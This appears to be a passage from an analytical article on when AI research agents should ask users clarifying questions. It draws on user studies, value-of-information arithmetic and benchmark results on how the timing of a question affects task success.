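| Good ones only | 3.65 | 72% | 2.96 | 90 seconds |
| One at every search, at least one of them good | 3.32 | 62% | 2.47 | 109 seconds |

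People who saw only good questions were the most satisfied and found the most, even though their sessions were longer than those without questions. When the system asked at every search, people who saw a good question among the others were no more satisfied than people who saw no questions. Order may also matter, since satisfaction averaged 3.28 in sessions where a good question came before a poor one and 3.04 where the poor one came first.

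Zou and colleagues mark none of the table's differences from the no-question group as statistically significant, and the ratings varied a lot between sessions. An earlier study, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), also found that good questions helped and poor ones did harm, which makes those two results more credible. It found that middling questions did harm too, but the satisfaction ratings above don't show this. So there is good reason for an agent to avoid poor questions, such as one about the wrong Bellevue, but it is less clear whether a mediocre question is better than none.

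A poor question probably burdens the user more when it comes from a research agent than from a search engine. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) reports that Bing puts its clarifying questions between the search bar and the results, and *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that people can ignore them and go straight to a page. Many people do ignore them, and in the Bellevue study they clicked an answer only about a quarter of the time when the question was poor, compared with about two thirds of the time otherwise. If a research agent stops until the user replies, the user has no results to skip to.

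### When people get tired of answering

People will answer quite a few questions if they can see that the questions are helping. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) showed people a product from Amazon, then hid it and asked yes-or-no questions to work out which product it was. After each answer, participants saw pictures of the 16 most likely products, and they could stop whenever they wanted.

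The experiment had two versions. In one, with 53 people, the system ignored wrong answers and used the correct ones, so it narrowed the search as efficiently as it could. In the other, with 48 people, it treated every answer as correct.

| | System used correct answers | System used people's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product, on average | 11.4 | 21 |
| Average time per answer | 7.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
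| Wrong answers | 17% | 12% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

Each answer took only a few seconds, so even 21 took little more than two minutes. Yet more than twice as many people gave up from fatigue when the system was performing poorly. The extra questions may have tired them, or they may have lost patience with questions that weren't helping. The experiment can't distinguish these causes, which would often occur together in practice.

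Participants also gave some wrong answers, even though they had read the product description just before the questions began. A user who has spent twenty minutes on something else may do worse. Wrong answers didn't become more common as the questions went on, but that doesn't rule out fatigue making people careless, because tired participants could stop and so wouldn't be counted in the later questions.

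Harder questions wear people out sooner. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compared ways to learn how people want an assistive robot to behave. Participants who chose between pairs of robot settings made about 41 comparisons before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes, and they suffered severe fatigue. They rated describing what they wanted in their own words as less of a burden on every scale. One participant who did this immediately after the comparisons found it tiring too, which the researchers attribute to leftover fatigue.

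Counting questions is therefore a crude measure of how much an agent demands of its user. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, propose a finer one:

cost of a question = 1 + (1 − readability ÷ 20) + (1 − value ÷ 10).

A judge model scores each question from 0 to 20 for readability and from 0 to 10 for value. A question has high value only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and it isn't already in the conversation or available through the agent's tools. Asking a battery buyer about power cuts might score 16 for readability and 9 for value, giving a cost of 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3. Asking them about battery prices in Germany might be just as readable but score 0 for value, because the agent could look those up, so the cost would be 2.2.

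To test the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations between agents and simulated users. In 60 pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, the annotators judged the conversation with the higher measured cost to be more tiring 75% of the time. The value scores alone predicted their judgments almost as well, at 73.6%, while the number of words in the questions predicted them little better than chance. In another 60 pairs, where the number of questions differed, the annotators found the conversation with more questions more tiring only 62.5% of the time. The annotators were reading other people's conversations, so they could judge whether a question looked pointless but didn't experience the interruption.

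The formula also gives the tenth question the same penalty as the first, which is probably too low for later questions from a research agent. A user who has already stopped work twice to answer questions may be further behind, and more likely to suspect that the agent can't manage alone. Later questions will also be worth less if the agent asks its best ones first. An agent can allow for this by increasing the penalty for each further pause. None of these studies measured how quickly the burden on the user grows, though, and the product search study suggests that it grows more slowly when users can see progress.

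### Why the same question costs some people more

An electrician can say at once whether their house has a three-phase supply, but someone else may have to check the meter. In the product search, people took 10.8 seconds on average to answer "not sure" and 6.6 seconds to answer correctly. Patience also varies. Some people answered only two questions about a product, and at least one answered 48.

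Personality may be part of the reason. Mark and colleagues found that people who were more open to new experiences finished interrupted work faster. People with a greater need for structure also finished faster, which surprised the researchers. Together the two traits explained 14% of the variation in time. However, the analysis used total working time under interruption, not the change from each person's uninterrupted time, so these people may have been faster at email even without interruptions. An agent would do better to learn from how each user responds to interruptions than to guess their personality.

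### When answering is worth something in itself

For some people, answering questions is partly a benefit. A buyer thinking only about electricity bills might realise, when the agent asks about power cuts, that backup power matters to them more than savings. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) cites earlier research showing that well-designed questions help people put their criteria for comparing options into words. Some users also want a say in the research, and would rather answer several questions than receive a report they had no part in.

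Zheng and colleagues also found that when an AI assistant asks questions, people can feel better about its answers but check them less. They had 180 people judge short answers about everyday decisions, such as which smart lock to buy. For half of the people, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before each answer. Everyone saw one correct answer and two that broke a stated requirement, for instance by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within one week.

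People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood than those who had not. They spent less time reviewing each answer, 55 seconds on average compared with 81. They accepted 76% of the correct answers unchanged, compared with 61% in the other group, but they also accepted more of the faulty ones, 52% compared with 39%.

Part of this may be because the assistant's answers suited them better. It followed the preferences people had given and chose at random for those it hadn't asked, so they had more reason to request changes. Stronger evidence comes from within the group that answered questions, who pointed out the error 37% of the time when it was in a part of the answer that no question had covered, and 23% of the time when it was in a part that one had. Even there, the parts covered by questions matched people's preferences while the other parts might not have,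 and a mismatch could have drawn attention to those parts.

The same thing could happen with a research report, which is far longer than these 200-word answers and harder to check. A buyer who told the agent that they want a long warranty may be pleased that the recommended battery has one, and not notice that the battery exceeds the price limit in their original request.

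## How can an agent work out whether a question is worth asking?

An answer helps a research agent only if it could lead to a better report. If the agent would write the same report whatever the user said, even a five-second interruption wastes the user's time. Using decision theory, the agent can estimate how good its report will be if it guesses now, and how good it will be on average if it hears the answer first. The difference is the value of information, and the agent should ask only if this outweighs the disruption of asking.

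Raiffa and Schlaifer developed the method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) for people who can run an experiment before making a decision, and Ronald Howard extended it in *Information Value Theory* (1966). In what Raiffa and Schlaifer call preposterior analysis, the decision maker considers each possible result of the experiment, finds the best choice for that result, and averages the values of those choices, weighted by the probability of each result. For a research agent, the experiment is a question, the results are the user's possible answers, and the choice is which report to write.

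### Working through the battery example

Suppose a user asks an agent for "a report on home batteries", and the agent believes there is a 0.7 probability that the user is a buyer and a 0.3 probability that they are an investor. The agent also needs a utility for each outcome, a number for how good that outcome is for the user. In this example, a report that matches what the user wants has a utility of 10, and a mismatched one has a utility of 2 because it will still contain a few useful facts.

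| | User is a buyer (0.7) | User is an investor (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report for a buyer | 10 | 2 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 |
| Report for an investor | 2 | 10 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 |

If the agent has to guess, it should write for a buyer and expect 7.6 points. If it asks and the user gives a reliable answer, it will write the matching report and get 10. The question is therefore worth 10 − 7.6 = 2.4 points. If the interruption is as bad for the user as losing 1 point, asking leaves them 1.4 points better off on average.

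Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the same steps in a general form. Let θ stand for what the user wants, b(θ) for the probability the agent gives it, and U(θ, a) for the utility of action a, which here means writing a particular report. The expected utility of an action is

EU(a | b) = Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a), summed over everything the user might want.

The value of acting now, V(b), is the expected utility of the best action. For each possible answer y to a question q, the agent works out what it would then believe, b_y, and the value of the best action under that new belief. The value of the question is

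VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b), summed over the possible answers.

The agent subtracts the cost of asking, c, and asks only if VoI(q) − c is above zero.

A more confident agent gains less from asking. If it believes the user is a buyer with probability 0.95, guessing yields 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6, and asking the same question would add only 0.4. If interrupting the user subtracts 1, the agent should go ahead without asking.

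Leaving aside the burden of asking, a question can't have negative value, because the agent could always ignore the answer. A theorem in the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* shows that if free evidence might change a decision, waiting for it is strictly better. But this assumes the agent uses the evidence correctly. A real agent may overreact to an answer, which is one way asking could make a report worse.

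### When the answer may be wrong

People sometimes misread a question or click the first option, and someone who plans to buy shares might say they want to "buy". Suppose the answer is right 80% of the time, whichever type of user gives it. The agent will then get the answer "buyer" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and "investor" the rest of the time.

| Answer | Probability of this answer | Probability that it is right | Expected utility of following it |
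|---|---|---|---|
| "Buyer" | 0.62 | 0.56 ÷ 0.62 = 0.90 | 9.23 |
| "Investor" | 0.38 | 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 0.63 | 7.05 |

Weighting the last column by the probability of each answer gives an average of 8.4, so the question is now worth 0.8 instead of 2.4. If interrupting the user subtracts 1 point, asking is no longer worthwhile.

An agent that starts out confident may have no use for an unreliable answer. If it believes at 0.95 that the user is a buyer, and hears "investor" from someone who is right 80% of the time, the probability of a buyer is still about 0.83. It would write the buyer's report after either answer, so the question is worth nothing. A user who said "investor" and got a buyer's guide would also be angry, which is another reason not to ask a question if the agent wouldn't act on the answer.

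*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a broader version of the principle, in which an answer can have positive information value only if it changes the agent's beliefs, its authorization, or the value of its later actions. The list includes authorization because asking permission can be worthwhile even when the agent is almost sure of the reply.

### A report for both readers

Instead of choosing between the two reports, the agent could write one that covers both readings. Suppose this report is worth 7 to either user.

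If the agent believes with probability 0.7 that the user is a buyer, being able to write a combined report doesn't change the value of asking, because that report yields 7 and the agent expects 7.6 from guessing. But if the probabilities are 0.55 for a buyer and 0.45 for an investor, guessing yields only 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 2 = 6.4. A reliable answer is then worth 10 − 6.4 = 3.6 without the combined report and 10 − 7 = 3.0 with it, because the agent can be sure of 7 without asking.

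The combined report is the best choice when the more likely reading has a probability below 0.625. A question is also worth the most in this range, so an agent that compares asking only with guessing will overestimate the value of asking when it is most unsure. The size of this error depends on how well one report can serve two readers. If the combined report were worth 9, the question would be worth only 1.

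### What a confidence threshold leaves out

A simpler method is to ask whenever the agent's confidence in its best guess is below a fixed level, such as 0.9. This accounts for how likely the guess is to be wrong, but not for the consequences if it is.

When an answer would be reliable and the agent would otherwise go with the likelier reading, the value of information is simply the probability of being wrong multiplied by the loss from being wrong. These invented questions show how that compares with a threshold of 0.9 when an interruption costs 1 point:

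| Question | Confidence in the guess | Loss if wrong | Value of asking | Threshold of 0.9 | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer or investor? | 0.70 | 8 | 2.4 | Ask | Ask |
| Prices in a table or in the text? | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Ask | Don't ask |
| Does anyone at home rely on powered medical equipment? | 0.95 | 40 | 2.0 | Don't ask | Ask |

The agent is least sure about the table, but a wrong guess there hardly matters. It is nearly sure that nobody depends on medical equipment, but if it is wrong, the user may buy a battery that can't run that equipment in a power cut.

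A threshold can still give the right result if it is set for each question, but no single threshold suits all three. If a wrong guess causes a loss of L and asking has a cost of c, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 1 − c ÷ L. The threshold is 0.875 for the first question and 0.975 for the third. The second is never worth asking because the cost is greater than the loss.

Scoring questions by how much uncertainty they remove can also favour questions whose answers don't matter. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give the example of a recruiter who could ask a candidate whether they would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Either answer can supply one bit of information, the amount needed to settle an even choice between two options, but only the first is likely to matter to the recruiter. *Uncertainty-Aware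 Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also uses uncertainty, but scores a question by how much the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. This ties the score to the task, but calculating it requires knowing the true goal, so the score can help to train or grade an agent but can't be computed during a conversation with a real user.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

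An agent can also think of something the user didn't request, such as a chapter on solar panels in the battery report. It can add the chapter, ask first, or leave it out. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for this kind of choice. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read a user's email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask first, or do nothing.

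Horvitz gives each combination of action and user intention a utility between 0 and 1. Here are some invented utilities for the solar chapter:

| | User wants the chapter | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Add it | 1 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the chapter, the expected utilities are 1 − 0.6p for leaving it out, 0.8 + 0.1p for asking and p for adding it. Asking has the highest expected utility when p is between about 0.29 and 0.89, so the agent should ask in that range, leave the chapter out below it, and add the chapter above it.

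These are also thresholds, but they come from the utilities and change with them. In one of Horvitz's examples, the user is deep in another task and would find an unwanted action more of a nuisance, so the system should need more confidence before it acts. If the user is so busy that asking has a utility of only 0.7 when they want the chapter and 0.3 when they don't, asking is never the best option, and the agent should switch straight from leaving the chapter out to adding it at p = 0.625. *Proactive Service Agents* generalizes the rule to any set of options whose expected utilities are straight lines in p. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility at the current p, and asking needn't come between inaction and action as p rises.

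Horvitz's rule needs less computation than calculating the full value of information, because someone sets the utility of asking instead of deriving it from what the agent would do after each answer. The rule suits a yes-or-no offer but is less suitable for choosing between several questions about a report, since each question would need its own pair of utilities.

### Testing the calculation

Dong and colleagues had language models do the whole calculation during a task. The model first estimates the probability of each thing the user might want. For each of a few candidate questions, it then predicts how the user might answer and estimates how each answer would change those probabilities. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result, if that result is positive. It repeats the process with the new information until no question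 has a positive result or it reaches a limit on the number of questions.

They tested this on four tasks. In a version of Twenty Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1. In medical diagnosis, it had to choose among 15 diseases using records of real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10. In flight recommendation, it saw which flights a user had chosen in five earlier rounds and had to predict their choice among three new ones. In online shopping, it had to buy a product from a request with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt" instead of a request for a medium red Adidas t-shirt.

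The agent competed with four simpler methods: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when it felt ready, and asking until its stated confidence reached 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Dong and colleagues combined the animal and medical tasks into one score, which the published figures show to be the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, minus the cost of every question. This table gives some of the results for the model they label GPT-4:

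| Method | Animals right | Diagnoses right | Questions per animal, per diagnosis | Score at 0.01 per question | Score at 0.05 per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 1% | 6% | 0, 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model decides | 68% | 53% | 17.8, 6.3 | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| Fixed, 10 each | 60% | 78% | 10, 10 | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Fixed, 20 and 10 | 87% | 78% | 20, 10 | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 59% | 65% | 8.5, 6.5 | 11.49 | 7.84 |
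| Value of information, cost set to 0.01 | 76% | 78% | 11.8, 8.1 | 14.14 | 9.10 |
| Value of information, cost set to 0.05 | 74% | 78% | 11.5, 8.0 | 13.97 | 9.07 |

Dong and colleagues highlight that the value-of-information agent scored 14.14 at the lower question cost, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. That is a clear win, but they tried no threshold above 0.9, and the 0.9 agent did worse partly because it stopped asking too soon. The fixed rule of 20 animal questions and 10 medical ones scored slightly higher than either, at 14.40, but a designer would have to know in advance that 20 was a good number. When each question cost 0.05, the same rule fell to 6.00, while the value-of-information agent scored 9.07.

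Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, though they seem to count some narrow losses as matches. Besides the loss to the fixed rule, their tables show a narrow loss for each model in the shopping task at the higher penalty per question, and two larger losses when Gemini 2.5 Flash played the combined game at penalties of 0.10 and 0.20. At 0.20, the agent scored −0.96 because it lost more to penalties than it earned from correct answers, so it would have done better to ask nothing.

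The largest reported advantage, 1.36 points, also comes from Gemini on the combined game, with the cost set to 0.05. A second table gives an advantage of only 0.26 for the same model, game and cost. Still, Dong and colleagues picked the alternatives' best of nine settings for each comparison after seeing the results, so coming close to them without tuning is a good result.

Evidence that the method responds to the stakes is less consistent. In one pair of examples with a cost of 0.05, the value-of-information agent stopped after 8 questions about an animal, when it was only 55% confident but already right, while the agent with the 0.9 threshold asked 17. For a diagnosis, the threshold agent stopped after 9 questions with the wrong disease, while the value-of-information agent asked 13 and got it right. Both examples fit the theory, but the animal game wasn't typical for GPT-4, whose value-of-information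 agent asked more questions on average than the threshold agent about both animals and diseases. Gemini's averages fit the theory better. At the same cost, its value-of-information agent asked about 4 questions per animal, compared with 11 for the threshold agent, and about 7 per diagnosis, compared with 9. It got fewer animals but more diagnoses right.

### When a correction is cheaper than a question

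All of this assumes the agent gets only one chance. If the user can correct a wrong guess afterwards, guessing is less risky and a question is worth less. In the battery example, suppose a user who gets the wrong report says so, and the agent then produces the right one. If the delay and wasted reading subtract 3 points, guessing yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 3) = 9.1. The question is then worth 0.9, down from 2.4. If a correction subtracts only half a point, as it might for a one-paragraph answer, the question is worth 0.15.

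*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that compares the expected value of asking before acting with that of acting first and perhaps being corrected. In a question-answering task where simulated users could easily correct the answer, its estimates often showed no benefit from asking first.

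How much a deep-research agent gains by asking first, rather than being corrected later, depends on how much work the correction would throw away. Changing an outline takes much less work than redoing an hour of research. An agent that shows its outline to a user who is still at the screen may therefore be able to guess at preferences it would otherwise have to ask about. Gulati and colleagues treat a question in the middle of a run as a special case of the same problem, where the question's value should depend on when the agent asks it.

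### Numbers from the model itself

In the battery example, the probabilities and utilities were given. A real agent has to estimate them, and bad estimates can lead to bad decisions. In particular, an overconfident agent can skip questions it should ask. Suppose 70% of people who send this request are buyers, but the agent estimates 95%. It will value the question at 0.4 when it is really worth 2.4. If interrupting the user lowers utility by 1, the agent will wrongly go ahead without asking.

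Dong and colleagues compared the probability that models gave their top option with how often that option was correct. The probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. A user's reasons for wanting a report are probably even harder to estimate. People have studied animals and diseases for centuries, but a model has little evidence about how many people who type "a report on home batteries" own shares.

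Utilities may be a bigger problem, because there is often nothing to check them against. De Lima and Yang had 11 open-weight models, with up to 72 billion parameters, score whether arguments were worth pursuing for particular objectives. Each model scored 10,082 combinations, and for most pairs of models the scores correlated only weakly to moderately, between 0.20 and 0.60. All 11 rated an argument about coalition politics as relevant to its original objective, adopting a multi-party system. When the objective was to oppose collectivism, three models gave the same argument scores of 0.97 or more, while the three Qwen models gave it almost zero. These scores aren't utilities for reports, and newer models' scores might be closer to each other. But they suggest that two agents could use the same formula and ask quite different questions because their numbers came from different models.

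The agent only needs to know whether the expected benefit of asking outweighs the burden of interrupting, so it doesn't need exact numbers. Suppose it is 70% confident in its guess about the user's preference and counts an interruption as a loss of 1 point. Asking for a reliable answer is then worthwhile if the wrong report would lose more than 3.3 points, so a loss of 6 and a loss of 9 both justify asking. An agent could try a few plausible estimates and examine them more closely only if they lead to different decisions.

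### Answers and reports that weren't on the list

Dong and colleagues restricted the agent to questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, because it has to predict every answer and work out the best action after each. They also gave it the full list of actions. A research agent can't list every possible report, and a user asked "Do you want to buy a battery or invest?" might say that they are writing a school essay. If the agent hadn't considered that answer, it would have underestimated the value of asking.

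Raiffa and Schlaifer acknowledged that a decision maker has to choose by intuition which options to consider before formal analysis can help. REVOIR uses a language model for that first step. The model proposes several descriptions of what the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. It also drafts candidate questions and responses, and simulates the user's answers in ordinary language. REVOIR therefore doesn't need a fixed list, but it still can't account for an intention that the model never proposes.

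When planning household chores to suit a user's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences, compared with 44% for an agent trained to clarify them, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than an agent that always asked. The users were simulated, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR a different model of the user from the one that answered its questions, so it couldn't predict the replies just by running the same simulation.

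More fundamentally, De Lima and Yang object that the value of information depends on a decision that the answer could improve, and an open-ended conversation, such as an oral history interview, may not involve one. Some research requests are similar, since a user who is merely curious about batteries may not be choosing anything. But the agent still has to decide what to write, so it can calculate how much an answer would improve that decision, as long as it can estimate which report the user would find most interesting.

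### Questions that only help together

Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both have the agent look only one question ahead, working out what it would do if it asked one question and then had to act. The agent can still ask several questions, because it repeats the calculation after each answer, but it may never start asking if the first question seems useless on its own.

Two questions can be valuable together even if neither has any value alone. Suppose a subsidy is available only to people who own their house and live in a particular region. The agent thinks each condition has an even chance of being true, independently of the other. A report built around the subsidy is worth 10 points to someone who qualifies and nothing to anyone else, while a general report is worth 6 to everyone. Without any answers, the general report is best. If the agent asks only about ownership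 and the user says yes, the subsidy report is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, so the general report is still best. The same is true if it asks only about the region. If it asks both questions, it can expect 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 points, 1 more than if it asks neither.

Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a sequential form of analysis that would detect this, because it includes the option of running a second experiment after each possible result of the first. The number of possible conversations grows quickly, though, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues chose limited lookahead because an exact solution is intractable. A remedy that needs little computation is to combine closely related questions into one, such as "Do you own your home, and which region is it in?"

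### Putting a price on attention

The agent must subtract a penalty for asking from the expected gain in the report's utility. The penalty has to be in the same units as that utility, and there is no formula for setting it. Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it doesn't need a tuned confidence threshold, but someone still has to choose the penalty per question and the rewards for being right. They apply the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that modelling the real burden on users is an open problem.

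One way to measure a question's burden on the user is to consider how much attention they would give up for a better report. Suppose a battery buyer would spend at most ten minutes to turn a mismatched report into a matching one, an improvement of 8 points. Each minute of the buyer's attention is then worth 0.8 points. In the earlier example, the buyer took 15 seconds to answer a question just before the run and 1 minute 50 seconds to deal with one twenty minutes in. That attention is worth 0.2 and about 1.5 points respectively, before adding anything for delay or annoyance. A question worth 2.4 points would be worth asking at either time, but one worth 0.4 would be worth asking only at the start.

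Ten minutes is a guess, and the figure will differ between users. LookOut let people enter their own utilities, or skip the calculation and set the two probabilities at which it would ask and act. Few people would fill in a table of utilities before requesting a report, but many could move a slider between "ask me more" and "get on with it".

None of these experiments tested the calculation on long research reports. In Dong and colleagues' animal and medical tasks, the agent knew the reward for a correct answer and could consider every possible final choice. REVOIR drafts responses and scores them against each thing the user might want, which is practical for short answers. A research agent can't write a full report for every reply a user might give. It could compare outlines instead, but then the calculation would depend on how well a model can judge a report from its outline, which these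 experiments did not measure.

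## At what point in the research should the agent ask?

A question loses value as a run goes on, because the agent has already done some of the work the answer would have changed. If a user reveals after forty minutes that they want to invest in battery companies rather than buy a battery, much of the searching was for the wrong report. An early question also takes less of the user's attention, since they are still at the screen.

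But an agent that asks before it has read anything can only draw on general knowledge. It might ask about something it could have settled by searching, or miss a question that matters, such as whether the house has a three-phase supply. The user may not be ready to answer, either. Someone who has never compared batteries may not know how much extra they would pay for a longer warranty until they see some prices.

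*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents on tasks of this kind. Each task contains three to five gaps that surface as the agent explores. To check that exploring was necessary, the researchers let Claude Opus 4.6 read the descriptions of the database tasks and ask questions, but not look at the database. It did worse, and the drop was smallest for contradictory information, probably because the contradictions often appear in the description.

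### How finished work limits the value of an answer

Gulati and colleagues describe the pressure to ask early with a simple model. They call the share of work that already depends on a missing detail the agent's commitment. If VoI(0) is the value of learning the detail at the start and C(t) is the commitment at time t, then

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t)).

The model defines commitment as the fraction of the steps taken so far that depend on the detail. Taken literally, this would put commitment at 100% as soon as the agent took one step towards the wrong goal. The model makes more sense if commitment is the fraction of all the detail-dependent steps in the run that the agent has already taken.

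In the battery example, asking whether the user was a buyer or an investor was worth 2.4 points before the run. Suppose the run has 20 steps, all of which depend on the answer, and the agent has done 8 of them. Commitment is then 40%, so the question is worth at most 2.4 × 0.6 = 1.44 points. The user's attention was worth 0.2 points before the run and about 1.5 points twenty minutes in. If the agent reaches step 8 after twenty minutes, the question is no longer worth asking, though it would have gained a net 2.2 points at the start.

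Other questions keep their value for longer. Suppose the agent plans in steps 1 and 2, searches in steps 3 to 16, compares the options in steps 17 and 18, and writes in steps 19 and 20:

| Question | Steps that depend on the answer | Committed after step 8 | Committed after step 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer or investor? | 1 to 20 | 40% | 90% |
| Is there a three-phase supply? | 13 to 20 | 0% | 75% |
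| Does a low price matter more than a long warranty? | 17 to 20 | 0% | 50% |
| Prices in a table or in the text? | 19 and 20 | 0% | 0% |

The agent loses nothing by asking about the warranty after it has finished searching, and by then it can tell the user what the longer warranty would cost.

Gulati and colleagues expected commitment to rise quickly for goals and context, because these affect all the agent's later work. They expected it to rise more steadily for inputs, such as which data file to use, because an agent can find some of these by exploring. Constraints were harder to predict, because an agent can break one without detecting it and may then have to repair work it had treated as finished.

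The formula assumes that the agent can't undo what it has done. This is true of an agent that has sent an email, but a research agent can usually discard its notes and search again. Suppose the agent starts over whenever it learns that the user is an investor, and the delay subtracts 1 point. Asking then yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, compared with 7.6 for guessing, so the question is still worth 2.1 points instead of 1.44. As Gulati and colleagues acknowledge, the value of asking can instead fall faster than the formula allows if the agent struggles to fit the new information into its existing work.

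The model also leaves out a reason to ask later, which is that the agent may not know enough at the beginning to ask the right question. Its starting value is what an answer would have been worth at the beginning, even if the agent couldn't yet have known to ask for it.

### Supplying the answer at different points

To measure how timing affects success, Gulati and colleagues took 84 task variants from LHAW, each with some information removed. They stopped the agents from asking questions and supplied the missing information in messages such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. For comparison, the agents also did each task with the information from the start and without ever receiving it.

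The experiment included over 6,000 runs with four models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2. Each model tried each variant three times under each condition, and Gulati and colleagues counted the three attempts as a success if at least one worked. The table shows success rates for MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair. Each pair is one model working on one variant.

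| Benchmark and missing information | Pairs | From the start | Never | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
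| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

On MCP-Atlas, giving the agent the goal 10% of the way through a task worked almost as well as giving it at the start. At 30%, it recovered only a quarter of the performance lost without the goal, and by 70% it made no difference. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Without being told which format, all the models chose JSON, which is meant mainly for programs. Models told at 10% that the user wanted CSV produced it straight away. When told at 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

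Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information on MCP-Atlas keeps its value until about halfway through the task, but the evidence is thin. When the information came 30% or 50% of the way through, the success rate was only 0.03 higher than with no information, a difference of about one pair out of 28.

MCP-Atlas runs last only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means the first or second action. A research agent that takes hundreds of steps might have until the tenth or twentieth step to ask about the goal, or it might go wrong after two steps, as the MCP-Atlas agents did.

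Timing made little difference on the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work. Agents rarely succeeded on it even with complete instructions, so supplying the missing information could improve their results only slightly.

Gulati and colleagues also measured what share of the actions before the message didn't appear in runs with complete instructions. In TheAgentCompany, this share was zero at 10%, because first steps such as opening a browser are useful whatever the user wants, and it rose to 21.7% at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. These figures are upper limits on the waste, since an agent may learn something useful from an action that a better-informed agent wouldn't have needed. A research agent's first searches may be more like the first steps in TheAgentCompany, since an overview of battery types would help both a buyer and an investor.

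### Can a late answer do harm?

Gulati and colleagues' figures don't support the general claim in their abstract that leaving any kind of clarification until after the midpoint makes results worse than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned a constraint 90% of the way through had a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for those that never learned it. Learning the goal, input or context at that point also helped. On MCP-Atlas, learning the input at 90% was worse than never learning it, but the difference was about two pairs out of 28.

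The SWE-Bench Pro results probably overstate the value of late information, though. Some tasks took a single action when the instructions were complete, so the message arrived at the first action in all five conditions, even the "90%" one.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests late information on a larger scale, with 165 web tasks such as finding a route on a map or looking something up in an online shop. In each task, the simulated user's first request lacked a detail, contained a mistake or had one condition too many. The agent started work on this request, then received a message from the user 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through the run.

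| Model | No message | At 20% | At 40% | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.9% | 47.3% | 55.8% | 54.5% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.3% | 47.3% | 44.2% | 41.2% | 42.4% |

Opus did better when the message came later, and Sonnet did slightly worse. For both, even a message at 80% was far better than none. Zou and colleagues suggest that stronger models can reuse their earlier work and repair only the part that has changed. They also report that weaker models lose more from late messages. But the published figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 match those for DeepSeek V3.1 exactly from 40% onwards, and the figures for Qwen3 and Mistral are identical at 80%, so at least some must be copying errors.

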